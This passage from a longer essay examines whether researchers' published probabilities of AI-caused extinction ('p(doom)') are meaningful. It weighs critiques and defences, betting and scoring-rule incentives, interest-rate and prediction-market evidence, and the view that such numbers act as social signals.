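### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

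A probability can accurately report what somebody believes without giving other people a reason to believe it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) rely on this distinction in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments acting on the probabilities, though they don't object in principle to assigning probabilities to one-off events or to forecasting the risk as an academic exercise. If two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, we would ask for their evidence. A government that restricts what people may do, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes them an explanation that goes beyond a number someone feels is right.

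Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a skeptic. One is to use past cases. A car insurer's estimate may change by only 20% or so depending on which drivers it counts as similar. For AI extinction, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps us judge whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. They accept that AI forecasts differ from others in degree, so a defender could reply that distant comparisons are still some evidence. But nobody has shown why those comparisons support 10% rather than 1%.

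A good theory can support a probability estimate for an event that has never happened. No asteroid has destroyed a human civilization, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power it would take to match a human brain, but these estimates depend on shaky assumptions and don't address loss of control.

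That leaves personal judgment. In the forecasting tournament that Karger's team ran in 2022, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. Their probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100 still ended up far apart:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

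Few people changed their minds, although the organizers paid for successful persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the forecasters' written reasons and found mostly "the same kind of speculation that everyday people do". One forecaster might imagine an AI persuading system operators to hand over control, while another might imagine an AI that looks for resources in space and leaves Earth alone.

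We often trust experts because they have been right before, even when they can't fully explain their judgments. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that predicting elections well doesn't show skill at predicting alien landings. They also doubt that ordinary forecasting scores can identify someone who exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores which one is better.

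That is too pessimistic, because a test doesn't have to use such a mixture. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose real probability is one in a million. Almost certainly, none of them will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the exaggeration starts to show after a few hundred questions about rare events. But a forecaster who passed this test on floods and plane crashes might forecast AI badly, and the alien example still applies.

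### The case for stating a number anyway

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that everyone makes forecasts, including people who dislike putting numbers on them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", a word about as vague as Scribner's "non-zero chance". They also expect that restricting AI development would increase the risk, and Hickman asked by how much.

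She also pointed to the months before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility" on January 28, while other commentators expected none. On Metaculus, the combined forecast was 34% in mid-December and 45% on the day Biden spoke. It jumped to 70% on February 11, and the invasion began on February 24. Anyone following the forecast could see how fast opinion was shifting, which was hard to tell from the verbal statements. This is good evidence that probabilities can be useful for unusual events, but it is weaker evidence about AI extinction, because Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works in geopolitics, and the Metaculus forecasters learned the answer within eleven weeks.

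In another of Hickman's examples, one person puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in a million, and another puts it at 10%. Both would raise their estimates if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first, who had given such an attack only a 1% chance, would go up to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, would go up only to 10.2%. The size of each change helps to show what that person had been expecting.

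The probabilities in the example aren't coherent, though. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe afterwards, already comes to one in 100,000, so the first person can't consistently start at one in a million. If Hickman had written "extremely unlikely" and "very unlikely", nobody could have spotted the mistake, which supports her point.

Another reply is that a decision still implies a judgment about probability when nobody gives a number. Suppose a town can build a wall for £2 million that would prevent a flood costing £100 million. If the council cares only about the money and votes against the wall, it is acting as if the probability of the flood is below 2%, even if nobody mentions a probability. Likewise, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments not to restrict AI development. That would be strange advice from someone who thought that AI had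 a 90% chance of killing everyone and that restrictions would halve that chance.

However, the council's vote puts only an upper bound on its probability, and only if we know what it values and how well it thinks the wall would work. People can also reject a policy for reasons other than its expected costs and benefits. A jury that acquits for lack of evidence hasn't decided that the defendant is probably innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict other people's freedom, so they can oppose a restriction without claiming to know that the risk is small. But if the danger is real, leaving AI unrestricted also harms people. One commenter on their essay asked why governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but not also insist on policies that help if it is high.

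Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest argument is against governments basing policy on these probabilities. With eight billion lives at stake, a 1% probability gives an expected loss of 80 million deaths, while 0.01% gives 800,000. The choice between those probabilities could decide the policy, and no one can currently justify that choice to a skeptic. Hickman's strongest argument is for stating a probability at all, because others can then compare it with their own, check it against the person's other answers, and see how it changes. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind each forecast, not to stop publishing.

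### Does the belief exist before anyone asks?

So far, we have treated Hubinger's 10% as a report of something already in his mind. De Finetti took this view of beliefs, writing in 1951 that a person's own belief "cannot be unknown to oneself". Ramsey was less sure. Bradley explains in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* that Ramsey thought we may be able to tell by introspection whether we believe something, but have no reliable way to tell how strongly. In Ramsey's view, when we think we are observing the strength of a belief, we are really judging how we would act in hypothetical situations.

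Ramsey later gave up his psychological reading of probability. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he treated it instead as a condition for consistency in a theory of how people choose, in which they aim for the best results on average. On this reading, Ben can have a 30% probability of rain because his choices about umbrellas and picnics fit that number, even if he has never thought of it. Most researchers have made few choices that would distinguish a 10% probability of extinction from a 15% one, since either would be reason enough to work on AI safety.

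People can also work out a number on request without making it up. Someone asked how many windows their home has probably doesn't remember the total, but they can picture each room and count, and they would get the same answer next month. A researcher might similarly arrive at a p(doom) of 10% from firm opinions about how soon superintelligence will arrive and how hard it is to align. Another researcher with no such opinions might choose 10% because it sounds serious but not hysterical, and would state it just as confidently.

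Asking again is one way to tell the two researchers apart. If the first learns nothing new, she should give roughly the same answer a few months later, while the second might say 3% or 25%. But people may repeat an answer because they remember it, especially if they gave it in public. After millions of people had read Hubinger's ">10%", he could hardly have given a fresh answer a month later. A researcher whose number did reflect a belief may also change her answer, because AI moves quickly and she may have learned something in between.

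Agreement between related answers is harder to fake. An interviewer could ask a researcher in January how likely superintelligence is by 2036, and how likely it would be to cause a catastrophe by that date if it arrived. In March, among other questions, she could ask for the probability that superintelligence causes a catastrophe by 2036. If the January answers were 40% and 25%, a March answer of 10%, their product, would suggest that the researcher was drawing on the same beliefs both times. An answer of 30% would suggest that at least one of the numbers came from the question's wording or the researcher's mood. Surveys have found that the wording of such questions can affect answers a great deal. The January and March questions need to be well apart because anyone who sees them together can multiply the first two answers to get the third.

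Many people probably fall somewhere in between. Christiano had no single settled number, since his answer could move between 33% and 66% from day to day, but he evidently wouldn't have said 1%. De Finetti called exact degrees of belief a useful fiction that makes the mathematics possible, and the encyclopedia entry *De Finetti, Bruno* notes that he allowed an upper and a lower bound in place of a single value.

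The method used to turn a vague belief into one number can also change the result. Suppose a researcher finds 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally plausible as estimates of the risk. The middle value is 1%, but the average is 3.7%. Narayanan and Kapoor note that forecasters judged by scoring rules like the Brier score do best by reporting the average, although the middle value may be closer to what we normally mean by someone's true belief. Two researchers with the same uncertainty could therefore publish numbers that differ almost fourfold.

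## Can the number be read as betting odds?

People may answer more carefully when a wrong answer costs them money. Judd (2018), in *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models*, relies on the principle that forecasters who believe their forecasts "should take bets at the odds they offer". By that standard, Hubinger should be willing to bet on his ">10%" if he means it, but he couldn't collect his winnings if AI killed everyone.

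### How a bet reveals a belief

Suppose a woman agrees to stake £10 to win £90 if it rains tomorrow. The bet is fair if the chance of rain is 10%, so she presumably thinks the chance is higher than that. If she then refuses to stake £15 to win £85, she presumably thinks the chance is below 15%. Her two choices put her estimate between 10% and 15%, although she never named a number.

Odds can also show how far a forecaster trusts her own model. She might charge 15p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and 95p for one that pays £1 if it stays dry, a total of £1.10. Because she only sells tickets, these prices don't expose her to a sure loss, and the extra 10p protects her against customers who know more about the weather than she does. Judd treats the extra 10p as a measure of her uncertainty about her model.

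Now suppose the woman stakes £10 to win £90 if AI kills everyone by 2036. She loses £10 if she is wrong and can't collect if she is right, because everyone is dead. She should refuse the bet whether her probability is 1% or 90%, and someone on the other side should accept any odds, so we can't infer what either of them believes from their choices.

### Paying the pessimist first

One solution is for the optimist to pay upfront and the pessimist to pay back more if humanity survives. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed on such a bet in January 2017, after Caplan (2017) had called Yudkowsky's fear of AI "fanciful". Under the terms given in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if there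 are still biological humans on the Earth's surface on that date.

To see what this bet reveals, let *p* be the pessimist's probability of extinction by AI before 2030, and let *r* be the yearly interest rate, after inflation, at which he values later money. At 2%, for example, he considers $100 now as good as $102 next year, assuming that he lives to spend it. Over *T* years, $100 now is worth as much to him as $100(1 + *r*)^*T* at the end. He will have to pay $200 with probability 1 − *p*, so he gains on average if

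$$100(1+r)^T > 200(1-p), \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{100(1+r)^T}{200}$$

The bet runs for 13 years, which gives these break-even points:

| Interest rate after inflation | The pessimist gains if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

A person who accepts these terms might therefore think that extinction by 2030 is more likely than not, or might only want money sooner. We can't tell which unless we know their interest rate. At about 5.5%, $100 doubles in 13 years, so the pessimist would break even if the risk of extinction were zero. Caplan saw this and described the bet as mainly one that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

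A refusal to bet is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a bank would lend the pessimist $100 at 4% interest after inflation. In 2030 he would owe the bank about $167, compared with the $200 he would owe Caplan, and neither could collect if the world had ended. So he should borrow from the bank first, even if he is nearly certain that everyone will die.

A shorter bet is better evidence of the bettor's probability because interest has less time to build up. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced that Greg Colbourn, who also fears extinction by AI, had accepted $250 and would repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date, less than four years away. Over four full years, the bet would break even at a 46% probability of extinction if the interest rate were 2%, and at 39% if it were 5%. If Colbourn saw no risk of extinction, the bet would make sense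 for him only if his interest rate were at least about 19% a year.

### Trust and the value of money before the end

The optimist also has to trust the pessimist to pay years later. If Caplan had thought there was a 20% chance that Yudkowsky would never pay, he could have expected only $160 even if he was sure of survival, a return of about 3.7% a year instead of 5.5%. A pessimist who privately sees a 20% chance that he will default also gains from the bet more easily. At zero interest, his break-even point falls from 50% to 37.5%. An optimist who worries about default could ask the pessimist to deposit the $200 in advance, but that would leave the pessimist with less money to spend before the end, when his reason for betting was to have more.

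Money may also be worth more or less to the pessimist than the formula assumes. A wealthy person gets little from an extra $100. Someone who wants to donate it to AI safety research, and thinks it would help prevent the catastrophe, may value it at far more than $100 and so accept the bet even if their *p* is fairly low.

Yudkowsky had an unusual motive for betting. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and the terms required Caplan to mention that Yudkowsky was trying to "exploit Bryan's amazing bet-winning abilities" to stop the world from being destroyed. This was presumably at least partly a joke, but someone with that motive would have a reason to accept almost any odds.

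The bet's odds also reflect the risk of extinction from causes other than AI. Caplan wrote that he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, because he couldn't collect whatever the cause. If an asteroid kills everyone in 2029, he wins the bet but Yudkowsky never pays him. A pessimist with a 30% probability of extinction by AI and a 10% probability of extinction by other causes should therefore bet as if *p* were 40%.

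### Scores that only survivors receive

Forecasting tournaments usually replace bets with a scoring rule. Normally, someone who believes *p* and reports *q* has an expected Brier score of

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

which is lowest when *q* = *p*, so honesty pays. If the event is extinction, though, nobody is there to receive the bad score in the first term. What matters to the forecaster is

$$(1-p)q^2$$

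and this is lowest when *q* = 0, whatever the forecaster believes. Someone who believes 30% and reports it can expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.063, while someone who believes 30% and reports zero can expect no penalty at all.

Reputation works the same way. Anyone who publicly gives extinction a probability of zero will look right in every future where people are around to check. The desire for a good record therefore can't be what makes superforecasters report their real beliefs about extinction, though this doesn't prove that they gave low probabilities to protect their records.

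Forecasters can also have reasons to misreport their probabilities for ordinary events. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) points out that tournaments which pay only the top few places reward people for distorting their probabilities. If a hundred careful forecasters all say 10%, someone who says 60% will usually do worse than they do, but may jump to first place if the event happens.

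### Predicting what other forecasters will say

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to pay forecasters without waiting for the outcome. The organizers recruit people with good forecasting records, split them into two groups, and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast, with bigger prizes for closer predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea as a coordination game. If everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the best estimate of the truth is the natural answer to agree on.

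Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on ten questions, on topics such as oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases, whose answers they could check within a month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. They told the first group that the most accurate forecasters would win a prize, the second that the prize would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters, and the third that the winners would be drawn at random. The first two groups did about equally well on the main measure of accuracy, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the group predicting the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

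These results show that the method can produce good forecasts where good evidence is easy to find, but extinction by AI is a harder case. Suppose three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modeling. Each outcome is stable because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. Karger, Monrad and colleagues show that one forecaster known to always do the work can push the others toward the careful answer. But this assumes that everyone who does the work expects to reach the same answer, and the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament still disagreed widely about AI extinction after months of work.

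The method can also reward people for hiding what they believe. A researcher who privately thinks 30%, but expects the other group's median to be 1%, scores best by reporting 1%. Karger, Monrad and colleagues hope to avoid this by recruiting forecasters who trust each other's judgment. They have a similar answer for someone with information that others may lack. If each of 50 people in the other group has a 10% chance of finding the same article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That works for public information, but searching won't turn up an unpublished result from inside an AI company.

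In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend the method for extinction risks, partly because forecasters would get feedback in days instead of decades. They accept that it offers "no objective truth", only agreement between people, and call it a silver standard, compared with the gold standard of checking outcomes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the participants in the 2022 tournament who were best at predicting other people's views also gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may have been better judges in general. But people with typical opinions may also find it easier to guess what others think, and most participants in that tournament gave low probabilities.

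### Interest rates as a giant bet

Millions of people make something like Caplan's bet when they make long-term loans. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) therefore argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should show whether investors expect AI to transform the world. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be much richer soon. Either way, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract lenders.

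An earlier post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish uses a standard equation called the Ramsey rule:

$$r = \rho + \sigma g$$

In this equation *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how much people discount the future (partly because they may die), *g* is economic growth, and *σ* measures how strongly people prefer to keep their spending steady over time. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. But investors who lent to the US government for 30 years at the end of 2022 accepted only 1.6%. Chow and colleagues conclude that either transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or markets are badly wrong and people who know better could make a lot of money.

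This is much better evidence against explosive growth or near-certain doom than against a probability like Hubinger's. If lenders wanted compensation for a 10% risk spread evenly over a decade, the interest rate would rise by only about one percentage point. The American 30-year real rate rose by more than that in 2022, from below zero in March to 1.6% in December, so the effect of a risk this size could easily be hidden by other causes. But a 90% risk over the decade, or about 21% a year, would push a 3% rate to around 30%.

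High interest rates wouldn't necessarily mean that investors feared extinction either, since they might be expecting enormous wealth. And while fear of extinction would raise rates, people who fear a disaster that leaves survivors, such as poverty or war, may save more, which lowers rates. If investors feared both, the two effects could partly cancel out.

Several economists doubt that even the link between growth and interest rates is reliable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, Chow and colleagues accept that rates might not rise if growth keeps bringing new products that people want to save for, although the risk of extinction would still raise rates.

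Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built one model in which AI raises interest rates and another in which it lowers them. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that the richest households will control the most AI labor. Everyone then wants to accumulate wealth before AI arrives, and one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%. His later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), allows people to benefit from AI unequally. Growth jumps from 2% to 11%, but the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. This can happen partly because people who expect AI to take their wages, and who own few shares in AI companies, have a strong reason to buy safe bonds.

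Evidence from bond markets hasn't settled the question. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bonds around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term interest rates fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. The declines came mainly around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner.

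On the simplest model, lower rates mean that investors became *less* worried about extinction, less hopeful about limitless wealth, or more pessimistic about ordinary growth. If the whole change came from the first two, each release lowered investors' yearly probability of extinction or limitless wealth by about 0.1 percentage points, or 2.9 points over all 30 releases. Investors would have had to start with a yearly probability of at least 2.9%, which is over 25% per decade. That is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi call the model's assumptions implausible. They list other explanations, including Maresca's, and say they can't tell from their data which is right.

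### What prediction markets can show

On a prediction market, people trade tickets that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. The price is normally a rough estimate of the event's probability. But a ticket that pays $1 if AI kills everyone by 2036 is worthless to hold until then, whether the probability is 0.1% or 90%. Someone might still buy it at 5 cents, hoping to sell it at 8 cents after alarming news. The price would then depend on what traders expect other traders to pay, much like a forecast under reciprocal scoring.

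Markets on smaller disasters can understate the risk that traders see, because prices leave out futures in which nobody survives. Andrews and Farboodi show that when two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on what investors expect in the futures where money still has value. Suppose traders give a 5% probability to extinction, 10% to a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity but leaves survivors, and 85% to neither. They put the chance of at least a tenth of humanity dying at 15%. But a ticket on that event can pay out only in the 10% with survivors, and survivors exist in 95% of futures. If a dollar is as useful after the disaster as before it, a ticket that pays $1 if at least a tenth of humanity dies would sell for 10/95, or about 10.5%, of the price of a ticket that pays $1 in any event.

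This matters less for smaller disasters. A market could reasonably estimate the chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down a power grid, or that governments sign a treaty on AI by a given date. It could also estimate when AI will reach some level of ability. These prices can help in judging parts of the argument for a high or low p(doom), but they can't provide the probability of extinction itself.

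### Careers and savings

If bets reveal so little, perhaps we should look at how people live. Caplan said in 2026 that he had never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, which he thought people who took their own pessimism seriously would obviously do.

Whether he is right depends on how high the probability is. Suppose a 35-year-old researcher gives a 10% chance of extinction in the next decade and expects little danger after that. By her own estimate, she has a 90% chance of surviving the decade and needing a pension, so she should save only slightly less than her friends do. If she borrows heavily, she will probably spend years repaying the debt. Somebody who gives 90% within four years has a much better reason to borrow, so a normal savings account is some evidence that they don't believe the number. Even so, they might not borrow, because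 most lenders want monthly repayments right away, or because they would rather leave money for the unlikely future in which their family survives.

People seem to change their plans when they expect to die early. Chow and colleagues cite a study of people with the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to around 60. Those who learned earlier that they had the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment that lengthened lives led people to save more and spend more on education.

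The evidence on shared dangers is much weaker. In their original post, Chow and colleagues reported that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war during the Cold War saved less, but their 2023 paper describes some research of the same kind as finding that they saved more. All of these studies also compare groups. Data on hundreds of researchers of similar age and income might show that those with a high p(doom) pay less into their pensions, but one researcher's pension can't show whether she believes 5% or 15%, because too many other things affect how much she saves.

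Career choices involve much higher stakes than a $100 bet, so they are better evidence that someone takes the danger seriously, but worse evidence for a particular probability. A person who moves into AI safety may think catastrophe is likely, or may think it is unlikely but that their own work could do a lot to prevent it. They may also like the work or the salary. Coxon and Hubinger both said publicly that AI could kill everyone, but one left Anthropic and the other stayed. We couldn't tell from their jobs alone which of them considered the catastrophe more likely.

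## Is the number a signal to other people?

Hubinger could have told only his managers how high he thought the risk was. By posting a number on X, he also warned the public, supported a colleague who had just resigned, and drew attention to his employer, whether or not he intended all of that. If the number were only a signal meant to influence other people, we would learn little about AI from it.

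### What forecasts are for

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and writer Tim Harford (2026) says that people make predictions for many reasons, most commonly as small talk. Predicting that Arsenal will win the Champions League starts a conversation and feels more intelligent than discussing the weather. Other people make predictions to gain attention or a reputation. Roger Babson, one of the first economic forecasters, wasn't especially accurate, but he heavily advertised the forecasts that succeeded. Some forecasts, such as those for traffic and weather, help people make better decisions.

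One of Harford's examples is the court astrologer of Louis XI of France, who correctly predicted that a lady of the court would die within a week. This alarmed the king, who decided to have the astrologer executed but first asked him to predict when he himself would die. The astrologer saved his life by answering that he would die three days before the king. We can't tell from his answer what he expected. A researcher who warns about AI also wants to change what listeners do, though the researcher presumably hopes the disaster won't happen.

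A number can also show which group someone belongs to. The online essay *In partial defence of p(doom)* describes asking employees of leading AI companies for their number. If they answer less than 1%, the author concludes they probably don't know the arguments, or are "maybe dumb in some ways". If they answer 80%, the author moves on to what people in their position should do. An employee who knows this and wants the author's respect has a reason to give a high number, but the same employee would have a reason to give a low one among colleagues who find the subject silly.

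### The critics after September 2026

Gold objected that anyone who states a probability seems to claim expertise. Most non-technical people who hear "10%" from Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, will take it for an expert estimate. But Hubinger graduated from college in 2019, and no established field has a record of predicting extinctions by AI. Epidemiologists forecasting COVID could at least study earlier outbreaks. Gold wants people at AI companies to explain how things could go wrong without giving a number.

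Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, wrote that the 10% "sounds scientific" but is "a hunch with a percent sign", since nobody has measured or calculated anything. In her view, readers are trusting the researcher's reputation because they have no method to trust.

A researcher can honestly report a probability and still give the impression that it was calculated. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, asks readers to imagine a financial adviser who tells clients their portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits to having guessed. The clients would be angry, even if the adviser really believed the figure, because they had assumed there was a calculation. Most probabilities the public sees, such as rain forecasts and the risks of surgery, do come from a known procedure. People who work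 on AI safety may understand "20%" as a rough opinion, but other people take it as the result of a calculation.

Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* makes the listener responsible for finding out how much thought went into an answer. A philosopher who has studied religion all her life and a teenager who has thought about it for two seconds can both say "I'm not sure" whether God exists. Neither has misled anyone, and a listener who cares about the difference can ask. This works well in conversation, but less well for a post with millions of readers, most of whom will never get to ask Hubinger.

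Valentine considers four ways around the problem and finds a drawback in each. Researchers can explain that no good models exist before they give their number, but others rarely include the explanation when they quote them. They can say "a small but serious chance", which leaves out the estimate. They can quote the median from a survey, which isn't their own answer. Or they can refuse to give a number and call the risk far too high, which tells people very little. Hubinger's "I personally think" was a short version of the first option, and it became "Anthropic researcher says" in several headlines. Even Shendruk, while criticizing the number, changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which would more than double the yearly risk.

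### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Shendruk also fears that the public will worry less about harms that AI is already causing. She points to a database of more than 1,600 incidents, including a scam in which fake videos of the Canadian prime minister helped cheat an 86-year-old woman out of nearly $1 million.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasized its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Participants were also much more worried about the immediate harms than about extinction.

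This is good evidence against the claim that individual readers have a fixed supply of worry about AI. It is weaker evidence about governments, which have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding and regulation. Harford makes the broader complaint that AI has drawn attention away from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and an experiment on present harms from AI can't settle whether he is right.

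### Fear, and why a signal can be sincere

In *The contagion of fear* (2026), the computer engineer Bryan Cantrill compares the warnings to a prank he regrets from his student days. He and some friends went into a crowded computer lab just before finals and announced that a virus was spreading through the machines. People screamed, pulled out cables and lost their work. When Cantrill and his friends admitted the prank, some people refused to believe them. Cantrill concludes that fear spreads much faster than any evidence that follows, so experts must be especially careful when they raise an alarm.

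But Cantrill knew there was no virus. If he had found one, shouting the same words would have been a truthful warning, and keeping quiet would have let other students down. So his comparison fits a researcher who doesn't believe the number, or believes it without good reason. It doesn't show that a researcher with good reason to fear a catastrophe should hide that fear.

The philosopher Eric Funkhouser goes further in *The Signaling Mind*, a book in progress, arguing that the main function of some beliefs is to signal something to others or to oneself. He calls these "both genuine beliefs and literal signals". A football fan may be sincerely certain that her team will win, partly because loyal fans show each other certainty. If Funkhouser is right, a researcher could likewise sincerely hold a p(doom) of 20% partly because respected colleagues do. We would then need to ask where the number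 came from as well as whether he means it.

### What "I am worried" leaves out

Gold's advice to warn people without a number also has a drawback. Someone who gives extinction a 0.5% chance and someone who gives it 50% could both honestly write "I am worried about AI". The first might want more money for safety research and the second might want all development to stop, but neither would learn of this difference from the other's sentence. Astral Codex Ten makes the same complaint about "unlikely", which can mean a 5% or a 25% chance, although a space agency might plan quite differently for those two chances of reaching Mars.

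*In partial defence of p(doom)* defends the number mainly as a way to locate a disagreement quickly. It argues that the next question should be "why?" and that the conversation should then be about reasons. The author gives a figure of around 80% but admits to being badly calibrated on such questions. If both people already know the arguments, the author would skip the number and discuss how humanity might survive.

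Harford doubts that swapping numbers leads to that better conversation. He retells a story about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers, who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never seriously asked whether it would be met by mainframes or by laptops and game consoles. Even a perfectly accurate forecast might not have helped the company. Similarly, two officials could agree on a 10% risk from AI without ever discussing what they should be preventing.

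Whether asking for a number helps therefore depends on what people do after they hear the answer. In a private conversation they can easily ask why, but most people on X saw the number without the reasons.

### Does the evidence fit a signal?

If public probabilities were mostly signals and reflected little real belief, we might expect people to choose round numbers, give different numbers to different audiences, carry on with their lives as before, and agree with their own group. Each of these behaviors is evidence of signaling only if people reporting real beliefs would be less likely to show it.

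Round numbers are hardly evidence of signaling. Shendruk's table of well-known figures contains ">0%", "10–25%", "10–30%", ">80%" and ">95%", all built from multiples of five, but people with a real, rough belief also round, as Christiano's "0.5 significant figures" shows. A researcher who wanted to look scientific would do better with 11.3% than with ">10%". Rounding loses information when a forecaster is very good. Astral Codex Ten cites studies in which events that superforecasters put at 23% happened closer to 23% of the time than to 20%, but nobody has shown that kind of skill for AI catastrophe.

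In his resignation post, which Solnit (2026) quotes at length in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If so, they do adjust what they say to their audience, but by sounding calmer in public, which is the opposite of what critics of AI marketing suspect. This is one former employee's account, and he gave no names or numbers.

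Published figures for the same person vary. Axios gave Hinton's as 10–20%, while *In partial defence of p(doom)* reports that he believes the chance is above 50%. He may have been speaking to different audiences, changed his mind, or given his independent impression on one occasion and his all-things-considered view on the other. To isolate the effect of the audience, someone would have to ask the same person the same question at about the same time, once in private and once in public.

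**Conduct.** *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) observes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had mentioned probabilities of about 10–25% but "stay firmly on the path of unabated AI development". This seems to be evidence against reading the numbers as sincere beliefs, but someone could sincerely believe them and still continue. Suppose one of them puts the risk at 20% if his company keeps going and 21% if it drops out and leaves the field to less careful rivals. He would have a reason to continue even if he meant both numbers, though believing them would also be very convenient for him.

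Since then, some of the industry's statements have changed. Fortune reported that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Days after Hubinger's post, Amodei published an essay on pacing, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they wanted it too, according to *P(doom)* (Ronacher, 2026). But a company gives up much less by asking for a slowdown than by slowing down. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, the philosopher Michael LaBossiere (2026) also points out that a company might want regulation for selfish reasons, since rich AI companies can afford to comply with rules that would keep new competitors out.

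Some individuals have given up more. Gowers describes how Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety immediately after he won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. Tsimerman also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed, so fear of AI wasn't his only reason. Gowers himself had avoided reading about the subject because he worried that a high probability would oblige him to act. He asked whether he could look his young grandson in the face if he came to believe in a 30% risk and made no big effort to reduce it. He would have had no reason to avoid the number if he had seen it as only a social gesture.

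AI experts tend to share their own group's views on risk, but the cause is unclear. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a tool that people can control, while those in the other saw it as an agent that people can't control. The experts also rated their agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

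People might agree with their colleagues to fit in, or because they have read the same arguments. A third of the experts in Field's survey had at most heard of the alignment problem, and the least concerned tended to know the least about AI safety. People who are already worried may also choose to study the subject. The survey can't separate these explanations, and it included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program.

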